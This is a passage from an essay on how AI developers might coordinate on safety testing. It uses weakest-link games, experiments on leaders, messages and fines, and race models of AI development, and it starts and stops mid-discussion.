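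Someone who arrives at 8:50 should go to the office, because the colleague may arrive at 9:00. Someone who arrives at 8:40 knows that both of them are early enough, but the colleague may arrive at 8:50 and therefore go to the office. The same reasoning rules out the canteen at 8:30 and every earlier time. Participants tried to meet in the canteen anyway, even when they shared very little knowledge and despite the heavy penalties.

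This habit could help a coordinator, because a widely circulated recommendation may work without strict common knowledge if every developer treats it as something they all rely on. But in a weakest-link game, one developer that thinks harder about what the others know could hold everyone back. The coordinator can avoid this problem by announcing its recommendation publicly, for example at a meeting where all the developers can see one another listening.

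An experiment by Chaudhuri, Schotter and Sopher (2009) supports the case for publicity. Dong and colleagues list it among the methods that have prevented some coordination failures. Groups played a weakest-link game and then left advice for the players who would replace them. The experimenters compared private advice with advice that was common knowledge or almost so. Groups were most likely to coordinate when the advice was public and delivered in a way that made it common knowledge. Private advice can persuade a player that high effort is a good idea, but it gives that player little reason to think the others have been persuaded too.

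The evidence from pairs is less clear. Devetag, Hosni and Sillari (2013), in *You Better Play 7*, gave players outside advice to choose the effort level that would be best for everyone, and varied how much each player knew about the other's knowledge of the advice. Even when both players only knew the advice itself, they chose the best effort level more often, and succeeded more often, than players who had received none. Under some conditions, knowledge at depth two worked better than common knowledge, the opposite of what the experimenters had expected. A player in a pair has only one other person to predict, so a small increase in confidence may be enough. The result is therefore a weak guide to five or more developers, but it suggests that formal common knowledge isn't always necessary.

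It isn't sufficient either. At Nottingham, every member of the group saw the leader's number, and all the players had heard the experimenter read out the rules. So they could be confident that everyone knew what the leader wanted, but not that everyone would do it.

### When followers already know the facts

In the global games model of leadership, followers with accurate information of their own learned little from the leader's example. Kyriazis and Lou (2023), in *It's Not Always the Leader's Fault*, a later version of that work, calculate how accurate that information has to be to cause problems. They say the leader has "maximum credibility" because it can't reverse its investment, but the followers may still not follow it.

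As before, θ is what each player earns if everyone invests, and a player who stays out earns nothing. If there are two followers and only one joins the leader, that follower earns θ − 0.5. Both followers learn from the leader's investment that θ is above zero.

How much this helps depends on what the followers already knew. Suppose a follower's own estimate of θ is zero. If the standard error of that estimate is 1, learning that θ is positive raises its expected value to about 0.8, and the follower should invest even if the other stays out. If the standard error is 0.1, the expected value rises only to about 0.08. The follower would then lose 0.42 on average by investing alone, so it must be at least 84 percent sure that the other will join before it invests.

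The leader's investment can also change what followers expect of each other. Suppose a poorly informed follower has an estimate two standard errors below zero. Once the leader invests, this follower knows its estimate was unusually low. The other follower's estimate has only about a 1 percent chance of being even lower, so this follower can expect the other to be more optimistic.

A follower with a very accurate estimate of 0.2 doesn't get this reassurance. It already knew that θ was positive, and the other follower's estimate still has an even chance of being lower than its own. If it thinks the other may stay out with an estimate below 0.2, it has reason to stay out too.

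As the followers' estimates become perfectly accurate, joining the leader is the only reasonable choice when θ is above

(n − 1) / 2n,

where n is the number of followers. That is 0.25 with two followers and 0.375 with four. When θ is between zero and this level, everyone would gain if all invested, but a follower can reasonably stay out for fear that the others will. A leader who foresees this can reasonably stay out as well, although it knows that joint investment would be worthwhile. The problem disappears if the followers' information is poor enough. According to Kyriazis and Lou's equations, the standard error has to be above about 0.17 with two followers and about 0.26 with four.

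The model shows that a credible leader can fail, not that it will. If every player invests whenever its estimate is above some cutoff, the only equilibrium is the one in which everyone copies the leader. Having a leader also never makes the outcome worse than if everyone moved at once. But in a weakest-link game, where one doubtful follower can spoil the result for everyone, good private information could do more damage.

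Large AI developers that run their own tests probably resemble the well-informed followers. They would need a reason beyond the leader's example to expect the other developers to follow, such as evidence that they have started testing too.

### What followers have to believe

Two separate doubts can stop a developer from following. A competitor may ignore the leader whatever happens, or it may be willing to follow but doubt the others. Let h be the probability that any given competitor ignores the leader regardless, and let m be the number of competitors whose choices a developer can't see. Let s be the probability that all m of them follow, provided that none is determined to refuse. Following then pays if

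(1 − h)^m · s ≥ c/a.

With five developers, m is four under a recommending leader and three after a visible first move. If h is 10 percent and the cost ratio is 0.5, following is worthwhile only if s is at least 76 percent under a recommending leader or 69 percent under a first mover. With the same h and a cost ratio of 5/6, following isn't worthwhile under either, even if s is 100 percent. For it to be worthwhile, h would have to be below 5 percent under a recommending leader or below 6 percent under a first mover.

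A lead organisation can therefore expect to raise effort to the level it recommends only if each follower believes the following:

- No competitor is likely to refuse regardless of what the others do. If one developer can manage only three months of testing, a recommendation of seven turns it into a refuser, while a recommendation of three may not.
- All the competitors have received the same recommendation and understand it in the same way, and they know this about one another.
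- The willing competitors expect enough of one another to act. It isn't enough for each of them to agree privately that seven months would be best.
- Any doubts that remain are small compared with what following would cost. Cheaper testing makes the same doubts easier to accept.

Penalties for developers that refuse would reduce h directly, but a leader that can only speak or set an example has to influence developers by changing their beliefs.

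Recent history affects all of these beliefs except the one about who has received the recommendation. The failed groups at Nottingham were given the same kinds of leader and the same payoffs as the new groups, but none recovered. If AI developers appointed a coordinator after a run of careless releases, they would have just watched one another choose low effort. The coordinator would probably have to give them a new reason to expect higher effort, such as a subsidy for testing or proof that the least careful developer had already changed its practice.

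## The two remedies compared in the same game

The experiments on messages and the experiments on leaders used different payoffs, group sizes and histories, so comparing their results can't show which remedy works better. Dietrichson and Jochem study both remedies in one weakest-link game. Their April 2014 working paper from Lund University analyses optional messages, compulsory messages and a leader who is the only one allowed to speak.

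### A model in which messages are costly

The players are identical. Each earns the usual weakest-link payoff, minus k in any round when it sends a message, and k is the same for all players. A message names an effort level and goes to the whole group. Players see every message, but they see only the group's minimum effort, not each player's effort. They remember one round and sometimes make mistakes or experiment.

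The results depend heavily on how these players form beliefs. A player treats the share of the group that has announced an effort level as the probability that this level will be the minimum, and counts a silent player as having announced last round's minimum. Suppose all five players chose 1 last round, and now three announce 7 and two stay silent. Each player then thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the minimum will be 7, which is enough to make choosing 7 worthwhile at a cost ratio of 0.5. This rule makes messages more powerful than they should be, because a more careful player would worry that either silent player could hold the minimum at 1.

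When messages are optional and a silent group is stuck at a low effort l, a player announces a higher effort h only if it thinks the chance of moving the whole group there is at least

c/a + k/(a · (h − l)).

With the payoffs from Kriss and colleagues' nine-player experiment, this threshold is 51 percent when a message costs 1 point and 54 percent when it costs 5. Nearly all of the threshold comes from the effort the sender would have to make to follow through on the message. Few players would expect one message to have an even chance of persuading eight others, so the group stays silent.

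If one player in a silent group chooses low effort by accident, everyone follows in the next round. The group can return to high effort through messages only if at least n · c/a players announce high effort by accident in the same round. With five players and a cost ratio c/a of 0.5, that means three players. Groups with optional messages therefore end up at the lowest effort when mistakes are rare.

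When messages are compulsory, announcing the highest effort is never worse than announcing anything else, because every announcement has the same cost, k. Eventually enough players announce it that the others follow, and from then on everyone announces and chooses the highest effort. Dietrichson and Jochem show that this holds for any group size, any message cost and any cost ratio below 1, as long as players think messages have some influence.

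The leader faces stricter conditions. It sends a message every round and chooses the effort it has announced, while the others say nothing. Followers give its message a weight w, which ranges from 1, if it counts no more than an ordinary player's message, to n, if they disregard the past entirely. The group settles at the highest effort if

w ≥ n · c/a

and the leader puts the chance that its message will work at c/a or more. If either condition fails, the group settles at the lowest effort. With five developers and a cost ratio of 0.5, the leader's word has to count for as much as two and a half ordinary messages. With ten developers it has to count for five. The condition on the leader's own expectations matters because a leader who expects to be ignored won't ask for more. Dietrichson and Jochem mention a 2012 experiment by Kriss and Eil in which team leaders sometimes failed to send costly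 messages that would have helped their groups.

Compulsory exchange therefore does better in this comparison, but the result depends heavily on the assumptions. The players are identical, so nobody is unwilling to make the effort. Followers also treat silence as evidence against a leader's recommendation, even though the rules forbid followers to speak. If they ignored that silence, the leader's message would be their only evidence, w would equal n, and the credibility condition would always hold. The result also concerns only effort and doesn't count k, which all n players incur in every round under compulsory exchange but only one incurs under a successful leader.

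Dietrichson and Jochem's simulations cover only optional messages. Across 45,000 combinations of settings, going from two players to ten reduced the average minimum effort after eight rounds by 2.0 to 2.7 levels, while raising the cost of a message from 1 to 9 points reduced it by less than 0.1. Real players seem more sensitive to this cost. In Kriss and colleagues' experiment, four of eight groups ended above the lowest effort when a message cost 1 point, and none of six did when it cost 5. *Let's Talk It Over* (Dietrichson, Jochem and Gudmundsson, 2017) presents a later version of the model and adds simulations of several communication routines. The journal version, *Why don't we talk about it?* (Dietrichson, Gudmundsson and Jochem, 2022), again finds that very small communication costs matter.

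### An illustration with five developers

Differences between developers, which this model leaves out, can reverse the ranking or strengthen it. In an example with invented figures, the five developers each pay $10 million per month of testing and gain $20 million for each month that all five complete. Each message from one developer to another costs $1 million in staff time and legal review. Under compulsory exchange, each developer sends its plan to the other four. Under a recommending leader, one developer sends the other four a recommendation to test for seven months and receives no reply.

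The table gives the combined net gain of all five developers after paying for messages. If they sent no messages and all tested for one month, the combined gain would be $50 million.

| | Compulsory exchange | Recommending leader |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 20, costing $20 million | 4, costing $4 million |
| All five test for seven months | $330 million | $346 million |
| One breaks its word, or ignores the leader, and tests for one month | −$210 million | −$194 million |
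| One can manage only one month and would admit it if asked | $30 million | −$194 million |

When both remedies succeed, using a leader saves $16 million on messages, which is little compared with the $300 million that the developers gain by testing for seven months instead of one. One false announcement does as much damage as one developer that ignores the leader. In either case, four developers test for seven months, and each ends up $60 million worse off than if it had tested for only one. The damage would be the same if the leader were the one that broke its word.

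The two remedies differ most in the last row. In an exchange, a developer that is short of testers can say so, and the other four then stop at one month, before spending anything on the remaining six months. A recommending leader doesn't learn of the shortage, so the four careful developers lose $240 million in total. If both remedies would otherwise succeed, the exchange is worth its extra messages once the chance that a developer is short of testers exceeds about 7 percent.

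These figures depend on several assumptions. If a developer could publish its plan once for everyone to read, the exchange would cost $5 million and the recommendation $1 million, so the leader's saving would almost disappear. With a leader, losses beyond the cost of messages arise only if the others trust the recommendation enough to act on it. Otherwise, all five would test for one month and lose only the $4 million spent on messages.

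The benefit of exposure depends on developers being honest. A developer that can manage only one month would have a reason to promise seven if it also profited when its rivals delayed their products. The exchange would then do slightly worse than the leader, unless somebody checked the developer's staffing and plans.

The others must also take a low announcement seriously, but the players in Dietrichson and Jochem's model wouldn't. If four of them announced seven months and the fifth announced one, each would see an 80 percent chance that the minimum would be seven, and the four would test for seven months. They would make the same mistake in the next round, because in the model compulsory announcements replace what players learned from the last minimum. So Dietrichson and Jochem's result in favour of compulsory messages doesn't depend on exposing an unwilling player, which is the main advantage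 of exchange in the five-developer example.

### When a developer has no reason to comply

Suppose instead that testing costs one developer $25 million a month because its systems are unusually hard to test. It still gains only $20 million for each month that all five complete, so each extra month leaves it $5 million worse off even if everyone else matches it. Going from one month to seven would cost it a net $30 million. One month is still its best choice, even if it believes every announcement and trusts the leader completely.

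The other four developers would together gain $240 million if the fifth tested for seven months, so they could pay it a little over $30 million and still be much better off. A penalty of the same size for stopping at one month would also work. If developers shared their costs as well as their plans, they could see where the payment or penalty was needed, although a developer that expected to be paid would have reason to exaggerate its costs. A leader that only makes recommendations wouldn't know which developer to pay.

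Le Lec, Matthey and Rydval (2012), in *Punishment Fosters Efficiency in the Minimum Effort Coordination Game*, compared fines with expressions of disapproval. In Jena, 256 students played in groups of eight with a cost ratio of 0.5. Every group first played eight ordinary rounds, in which players saw everyone's effort but no names. Most groups fell to the lowest effort or close to it. For the next eight rounds, eight groups carried on as before. In twelve other groups, players could send one another free disapproval points after seeing the efforts. In the last twelve, they could fine one another. Each punishment point cost the sender 10 cents and the recipient 20 cents, which is as much as the recipient would save by lowering their effort by one level.

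Disapproval worked better at first, but fines worked better by the end. Average effort in the first round of the new stage was 5.0 with disapproval and 4.5 with fines. By the last round it had fallen to 2.6 with disapproval and 3.9 with fines. In eight of the twelve groups with fines, the minimum effort was higher in the last round than it had been eight rounds earlier. That was true of two of the twelve groups with disapproval and none of the groups with neither remedy.

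Players sent almost 13,000 disapproval points but only 657 punishment points, 80 percent of them in the first four rounds. Nine in ten punishment points went to somebody who had made less effort than the sender. Half of the disapproval points passed between players who were both making the lowest effort, and many recipients said afterwards that the points hadn't influenced them.

Even with fines, four of the six groups that had been at or near the lowest effort before fines became available ended there again. After paying for fines, players earned less than those in the unchanged groups during the first two rounds and significantly more only in the last. Since groups seemed to need fewer fines as time went on, a longer experiment might have shown a larger benefit. The experiment doesn't compare fines with compulsory announcements, because players expressed disapproval after the effort and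 didn't say what they would do next.

Another way to stop players from going back on their word is to make their announcements binding. *Bidding with money or action plans?* (Sherstyuk, Karmanskaya and Teslia, 2016) tested this with students in Novosibirsk and Hawaii. The experiment drew on Russia's 2012 allocation of mobile phone licences, for which companies had to propose investments. In each of 15 rounds, eight players each proposed an effort from 1 to 7. The four with the highest proposals then played a weakest-link game with a cost ratio of 0.5, and the others earned nothing. The winners had to carry out their proposals in one version of the experiment, while in another they learned the lowest winning proposal and could then revise their own.

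| Version | Sessions or groups | Average minimum effort | Earnings as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four players, no proposals | 8 | 2.79 | 61% |
| Revisable proposals | 5 | 5.33 | 79% |
| Binding proposals | 5 | 6.97 | 100% |

With revisable proposals, every player proposed 7 in every round. The winners then kept to 7 in two of the five sessions, but in the other three their efforts varied and were often lower. Sherstyuk and colleagues call the second pattern "babbling", because players made high proposals only to be selected and the others learned nothing from the proposals. The difference between binding and revisable proposals was not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with five sessions of each. But all five binding sessions came close to the maximum, as the theory predicts.

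Binding proposals did more here than remove doubt, because players also had to compete for a place. In the model, competition pushes everyone to the highest proposal if

(N − K)/N · B > c,

where N players compete for K places and B is what a place is worth when everyone makes the lowest effort. In the experiment the left side was 35 points and c was 10. If a government offered four licences to five AI developers, and a month of testing cost each of them $10 million, a licence would have to be worth more than $50 million even at the lowest effort. The government would also have to stop the fifth developer from operating. A developer with unusually expensive testing could then lose its place instead of holding everyone back, which neither an ordinary exchange nor a recommendation can achieve.

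### Promising to match the others

A binding promise of seven months is risky for a developer whose competitors haven't made one. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (Gudmundsson and Hougaard, 2026; first posted in 2025) proposes a promise without this risk. Each player commits to match the lowest effort among the others. The players make these commitments through smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that run automatically and that nobody can change afterwards. Each player deposits the most it might have to spend, and a central program works out which efforts are consistent with all the commitments, carries them out and returns the rest of the money.

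If all five developers commit to match, both seven months each and one month each are consistent with their commitments. Gudmundsson and Hougaard assume that players judge a set of commitments by the consistent outcome they like best. Everyone likes seven months best, so they expect that outcome. In practice, somebody would have to write the program to select the highest consistent effort. If one developer insisted on one month, the program would assign one month to all five, and nobody would waste $60 million.

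Gudmundsson and Hougaard prove that matching the minimum is the only rule that both does at least as well for a player as conforming to whatever common rule the others have adopted, and responds only to differences in the others' efforts that affect the player's own payoff. The result is stronger when making an effort lowers a player's payoff so much that a player at the highest level, with somebody else one level below, does worse than if everyone had made no effort. In that case, no other rule does better against players who never respond to more effort with less. They conclude that such commitments could in principle allow "any large group of strangers to coordinate on their very first attempt".

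This is a theoretical result, and it requires a > c for every player. The developer that pays $25 million a month would commit to one month, and the rest would match it. The method also suits money better than work, because a program can release a deposit but can't verify that seven months of testing were thorough. Developers would need an auditor they all trusted for that.

The developers could get some of the same protection by testing one month at a time, with each continuing only after an auditor had confirmed that all the others had finished the previous month. If one dropped out, the others would lose $10 million each instead of $60 million. This is an inference from the theory, and Gudmundsson and Hougaard report no experiment in which people played the weakest-link game this way.

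### Using both remedies together

A leader's recommendation gives developers a common target, and by exchanging information they can learn whether the others can and will meet it. Experimenters have tested some partial combinations of the two. Brandts and Cooper's firms did better when employees could write back to the manager, but the failed groups at Nottingham didn't recover when members could see everyone's past efforts. Neither experiment let followers both hear a recommendation and see one another's announcements before choosing. Dietrichson and Jochem leave combining different forms of communication to future research.

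There is reason to expect the full combination to work better than either remedy alone. In Dietrichson and Jochem's model, a leader with no special credibility in a group of five fails at a cost ratio of 0.5, because its message is only a fifth of the evidence. If two followers publicly confirmed that they would choose the highest effort, the three announcements together would be enough to persuade the other two players.

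The stricter calculation, in which a developer needs every competitor to be careful, gives a similar result. An exchange that raised each developer's confidence in every competitor from 70 to 80 percent would not be enough without a leader. With a leader, it would lower the required chance that all the others follow the recommendation together from 34 to 15 percent. These figures assume that the exchange doesn't weaken the leader's influence.

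Requiring developers to announce their plans first could undermine a recommendation that would otherwise have worked. Suppose they would all have followed a recommendation of seven months because each assumed the others would. If they have to announce their plans, one cautious developer might say three months only because it doubts the others, and the rest would then have good reason to stop at three. Without the announcements, it might have kept its doubts private and followed the recommendation. So a rule that reveals when a developer is unwilling to cooperate can also expose one that is merely nervous, and the others may not be able to tell which it is.

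A coordinator could reduce this problem by first asking each developer how many months it could manage if all the others did the same, so that the answer reflects what it can do rather than what it fears the others will do. It could then recommend a level that all of them can reach, or arrange help for the one holding the others back, and have every developer confirm publicly before testing starts. If one of the five developers acted as coordinator, it would collect four answers, send four recommendations, collect four confirmations and circulate them to the other four. This would take 16 messages instead of the 20 in a full exchange, or 36 instead of 90 with ten developers. The developers would have to trust the coordinator to report the answers accurately, unless it circulated the originals with its recommendation.

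## Whether AI developers face a weakest-link game or a race

In a weakest-link game, a developer that has promised seven months of testing and expects the others to do the same will keep its promise, because it would lose more than it gained by stopping early. Real AI developers may instead be in a race, where a company that releases its system a month before its careful competitors might win customers from them. If those customers are worth enough, the company does best by testing for less time than its competitors. It then lacks the incentive to keep its promise that both information sharing and a designated coordinator rely on.

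### When undercutting pays

The five-developer example needs only one more number to show this. Suppose a developer gains b in extra sales for each month by which it beats all the others to market. If all five plan to test for seven months and one stops at six, it saves $10 million, loses $20 million because the minimum has fallen, and gains b. Undercutting therefore pays if

b > a − c,

which is $10 million here. The same comparison applies at every common level above one month, so the only equilibrium is for all five to test for one month. They would each still earn $60 million more if they all tested for seven, so this is a prisoner's dilemma.

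A smaller head start leaves the weakest-link game intact but makes it harder. If a developer gets the head start only when all the others are careful, and loses nothing by releasing after a careless competitor, high effort pays when

q ≥ c/(a − b).

With b at $5 million, the developer has to be 67 percent sure, rather than 50 percent, that all the others will be careful. If the others act independently, it has to be 90 percent sure of each one, compared with 84 percent without the head start. A developer that also lost customers by being late would need to be even more confident.

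*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written at OpenAI, lists five conditions that make cooperation between AI companies more likely. Most correspond to a quantity in the example, shown here in parentheses. The conditions are that companies trust one another (high p), gain a lot from cooperating together (large a − c), lose little if they are careful and the others aren't (low c), gain little by exploiting the others' care (low b), and all suffer badly if nobody cooperates.

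Askell and colleagues think competition can produce a race to the bottom, in which each company cuts safety to get ahead and the others respond by doing the same. But they say they are analysing pessimistic scenarios, where being first to market brings at least a moderate advantage. Companies that enter a market later can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some studies find that these benefits often outweigh the leader's head start. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, yet they don't generally race to the bottom. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and customers make a drug company pay for more of the harm it causes. So AI companies could be in a race now and stop racing if the law changed.

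### Three kinds of information

Whether sharing information helps also depends on what developers share. They could tell one another how capable their systems are, how much effort they put into safety, or which safety methods work.

The experiments on announcements and reports tested the effect of sharing information about safety effort. This information changes p, a developer's estimate of each competitor's safety effort. In a race with a large b, it does no good, because a developer that learns its competitors are careful also learns that it can overtake them.

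Sharing information about safety methods changes the payoffs. If developers shared a testing tool that cut the cost of a month's testing from $10 million to $6 million, each would need 74 percent confidence in every competitor, down from 84 percent, when b is zero. With the tool, undercutting would pay only if a month's head start were worth more than $14 million. Sharing methods therefore helps in either game, although developers may use some of the added safety to move faster.

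A developer can use information about capabilities to see who is ahead and by how much. This wouldn't matter in a pure weakest-link game, where a lead has no value. In a race, it can change how much risk developers take, though theorists disagree about whether they take more risk or less.

### When knowing who is ahead raises the risk

The best-known argument for secrecy comes from a 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) describes the model before proposing changes to it. Each team i has a capability xᵢ and chooses a level of safety sᵢ, which slows the team down. The team with the highest xᵢ − sᵢ wins and builds the technology. The technology works with probability sᵢ, and otherwise a disaster affects everyone.

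Suppose two teams are racing, and the weaker one would give up all safety to win. If the stronger team has a capability of 0.9 and knows that its rival has 0.2, it can choose a safety level just below 0.7 and still be certain of winning. The chance of disaster is then about 30 percent. If it knows that its rival has 0.8, it must lower its safety level to just below 0.1 to be certain of winning, and the chance of disaster is about 90 percent. Knowing each other's capabilities makes an uneven race safer and a close race more dangerous. Armstrong and his co-authors found that when teams are hostile enough, the harm from this knowledge outweighs the benefit in a large share of the settings they considered.

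Emery and colleagues object that this result depends on the tiniest lead guaranteeing victory. In their own model of two competitors, a lead only improves the odds, by an amount that depends on how decisive the race is. In a common version of such a formula, with a decisiveness of m, the leader wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−m · lead)).

A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 percent chance of winning when m is 1 and 99 percent when m is 50. Armstrong and his co-authors' model corresponds to an infinite m.

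Emery and colleagues also find that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than each competitor knowing only its own when small leads decide the race, but often safer when they don't. Competitors gain less from cutting corners when small leads matter less, and when capabilities are public, all but the closest rivals respond by investing more in safety. A competitor that knows only its own capability may still fear that the race is close and keep taking risks. Emery and colleagues think real technology races are noisy, because progress can come from more computing power or better algorithms, and nobody knows beforehand which investment will succeed.

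The leading AI developers may not benefit much from this, because close rivals are the exception. If a compulsory exchange revealed that five developers were almost level, each might conclude that a little less testing would put it in front. The 2022 draft (a later version appeared in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in 2024) treats safety as a single decision made before the race is over, so competitors can't respond to what they see each other do.

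In the 2016 model, only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery and colleagues instead let overall safety depend on a weighted sum of what the winner and the loser invest. They also find that, for plausible weights, the risk of disaster rises as the loser's investment counts for more. One reason is that losers tend to be weaker competitors, who cut more corners. The other is moral hazard, in which each competitor relies on the others' investments and makes less effort itself.

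Emery and colleagues compare the weighted sum to cutting carbon emissions and contrast it with building a dyke. When a reward depends on average effort, as it does here, a developer might do best by making little effort even if being first were worth nothing. So AI developers are in a weakest-link game only if b is low and their safety depends on the least careful of them.

### Restraint when competitors can respond

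Developers in a long race can watch one another and change speed, which may make them more willing to hold back than they would be in a single decision. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models when profit-seeking firms would slow down without government intervention.

Two firms choose how fast to advance at every moment, from zero (a pause) to one (racing). The capability frontier is the leading firm's capability level. The safety threshold is the highest level that safety research and institutions can handle, and it rises at a fixed speed g, between zero and one. There is no risk of disaster while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk stays the same or rises as the gap widens. Firms can avoid this risk by pacing, or advancing together at the speed of the threshold.

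A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's, where α is greater than β. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a single measure of how dangerous it would be to race from the threshold onwards. In one example, Fudenberg and Koh set α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5.

| Effective hazard | In the example | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|---|
| Low: below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
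| Middle: between the two limits | 0.5 to 1 | Either racing or pacing |
| High: above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing, but not racing at all times |

The lower limit is the extra profit growth that both firms get when they race instead of pacing. If the hazard is below this limit, each firm prefers to race even if its rival would join it in slowing down. The upper limit is higher because a firm that slows down alone gives up its own growth while its rival keeps advancing. If the hazard is above the upper limit, the leading firm would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did.

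The middle region resembles the weakest-link game because both firms prefer pacing but neither can bring it about alone. Fudenberg and Koh set the hazard at 0.9 in the example. Under their formulas, permanent pacing from a level start is then worth 0.40, measured relative to a firm's initial profit, and permanent racing is worth 0.345. A firm with a small lead gets 0.340 if it slows down until its rival catches up and the rival then keeps racing. That is about 1.5 percent less than it would have earned by racing, while successful pacing is worth 16 percent more than racing.

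A leader might therefore make a difference in the middle region by giving both firms a reason to expect pacing. This is an inference, since Fudenberg and Koh don't include messages or a coordinator in their model. In the low region, a recommendation to slow down would fail however credible the leader was. In the high region, the firms could sustain pacing without a leader, though one might still help them settle on it.

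Even in the middle region, a firm that led by example would find it hard to judge whether its example was working. When the leader slows down, the other firm races to catch up under both the pacing and racing equilibria. After catching up, it slows down under the pacing equilibrium but keeps racing under the racing equilibrium, so the leader can't tell which is happening until it has lost its lead. A company that slowed down, then gave up because its competitors moved faster than it expected, might have abandoned a slowdown that was about to work. A coordinator could help by getting the other firms to say beforehand what they would do once they had caught up.

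A leader following the pacing strategy also keeps racing if the frontier is already far above the threshold, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long. Faster progress on safety widens the range of hazards at which pacing is possible. With a constant hazard of 0.45, the firms in the example are in the low region, but they would be in the high region if g, the rate of safety progress, rose from 0.5 to 0.8. Fudenberg and Koh treat g as fixed. If sharing safety methods could raise it, that might do more to restrain firms than any announcement.

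In the model, both firms also know the hazard. Real developers disagree about it, and a developer that put it at 0.4 would race against one that put it at 0.9. A coordinator with good evidence of danger could help by persuading the first developer that racing is a mistake.

### Why hidden progress makes restraint harder

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm sees its rival's systems only when the rival deploys them, after a lag of L. A firm that breaks a pacing agreement can therefore advance at full speed for a time L before its rival notices, which gives it a lead of L · (1 − g). The rival then starts racing too but can't close the gap, so a longer lag makes cheating more profitable.

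In the middle region, firms can sustain pacing only if the lag is short enough. With the example's other values and a constant hazard, the longest tolerable lag under the paper's formula is about 0.20 units of time when the hazard is 0.7 and about 0.61 when it is 0.9. The units are arbitrary and can't be converted into months, but the figures show that developers need to see one another's progress sooner when the danger is less severe. Firms can't sustain pacing at any lag in the low region, while in the high region they can sustain it however long the lag is.

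Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators such as METR could shorten the lag by tracking systems before deployment. In their model, information about capabilities makes racing less attractive, whereas in the 2016 model it can make racing worse. The difference comes mainly from timing. In the 2016 model, a competitor uses the information to work out how much safety it must give up to win, and then the game ends. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a competitor can use it to punish cheating later, and that threat deters both firms from cheating. An exchange that reported capabilities once, just before a decisive release, would be closer to the 2016 model, while one that reported continuously on internal systems would be closer to Fudenberg and Koh's.

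### Whether competitors follow a slowdown

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, are more optimistic about leading by example. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means systems that could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three work, they find that if one firm can convincingly commit to a slower and safer approach, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off.

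In the model, each firm puts more of its resources into speed as the number of firms in the market grows. Beyond a critical number, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. UChicago Harris quotes Dziuda's explanation that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but whether it makes disaster more or less likely depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number.

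Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that when one lab slows down, its competitors may either slow down or speed up. In the model, labs compete for a commercial prize, and each also has a stake that it keeps unless there is a catastrophe. When one of N labs slows down slightly, the others slow down only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times as large as each lab's stake. If it is smaller, they speed up. The prize has to be more than three times the stake for three labs, and more than 15 times for five. With the same prize and stake, a lab that slows down may therefore lead the others to slow down if there are three labs but to speed up if there are five.

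In Gan's main calculation, three labs are progressing from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use to make its models more capable. A catastrophe at any lab ends the prospects of all three. A year's head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a given rival to the prize by 2.5.

| Arrangement | Share of computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
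|---|---|---|
| All three labs race | 50% | 75% |
| All race, but each must spend 25% on safety instead of 5% | 75% | 54% |
| One lab slows to 0.06% and the others respond | 35% at the other two | 57% |
| Labs choose freely, but being early doesn't help win the prize | 0.33% | 12% |
| A common rule sets every lab's share | 0.06% | 6% |

A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if that month reduces the cumulative hazard by at least 8.3 percentage points. Under the common rule, 0.25 points is enough. Most of the difference comes from the prize, and the rest comes from each lab counting only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds.

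Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary agreement of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed. If the audits led each lab to spend five times as much on safety, the labs would race faster in response, but the risk would still fall by about 21 percentage points. The common rule with the same safety spending would reduce the risk to 4 percent. In a separate calculation, where safety research becomes more productive, faster racing cancels 26 to 34 percent of the benefit. Sharing safety methods could similarly lead labs to race faster.

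The calculation gives little evidence of how strong the race is. The 75 percent risk comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, and chooses a value for the importance of being early that fits this assumption. If the starting risk is 25 percent instead, the common rule lowers it to about 4 percent, and the prize accounts for less of the difference.

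The conclusion that voluntary slowdowns collapse also depends on how Gan sets up the game. Each lab picks one share and keeps it throughout, so no lab can respond to cheating by speeding up. That response sustains pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's middle region. Gan acknowledges that strategies that change over time could alter the results.

If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, because each lab's research would advance them all. In Gan's model, they would then slow down as much as under the common rule. In practice, companies would publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals could use what they published. A rule that required developers to report how advanced their systems are, but not how they built them, would show who is ahead without removing their lead.

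### How people behave in a race

Experiments on this subject are rare. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports one in which 338 people recruited online raced in pairs. In each round they chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Safe earned 1 point if the other player chose Safe and 0.6 if the other chose Unsafe, while Unsafe earned 2.4 and 2 respectively. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player in front at the end won 100 points, and tied players shared them.

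Unsafe choices also carried a private risk. A player who won or tied could lose all their earnings, with a probability equal to the maximum risk (10, 60 or 90 percent) multiplied by the share of rounds in which they chose Unsafe. If the maximum was 90 percent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in a third of the rounds faced a 30 percent risk.

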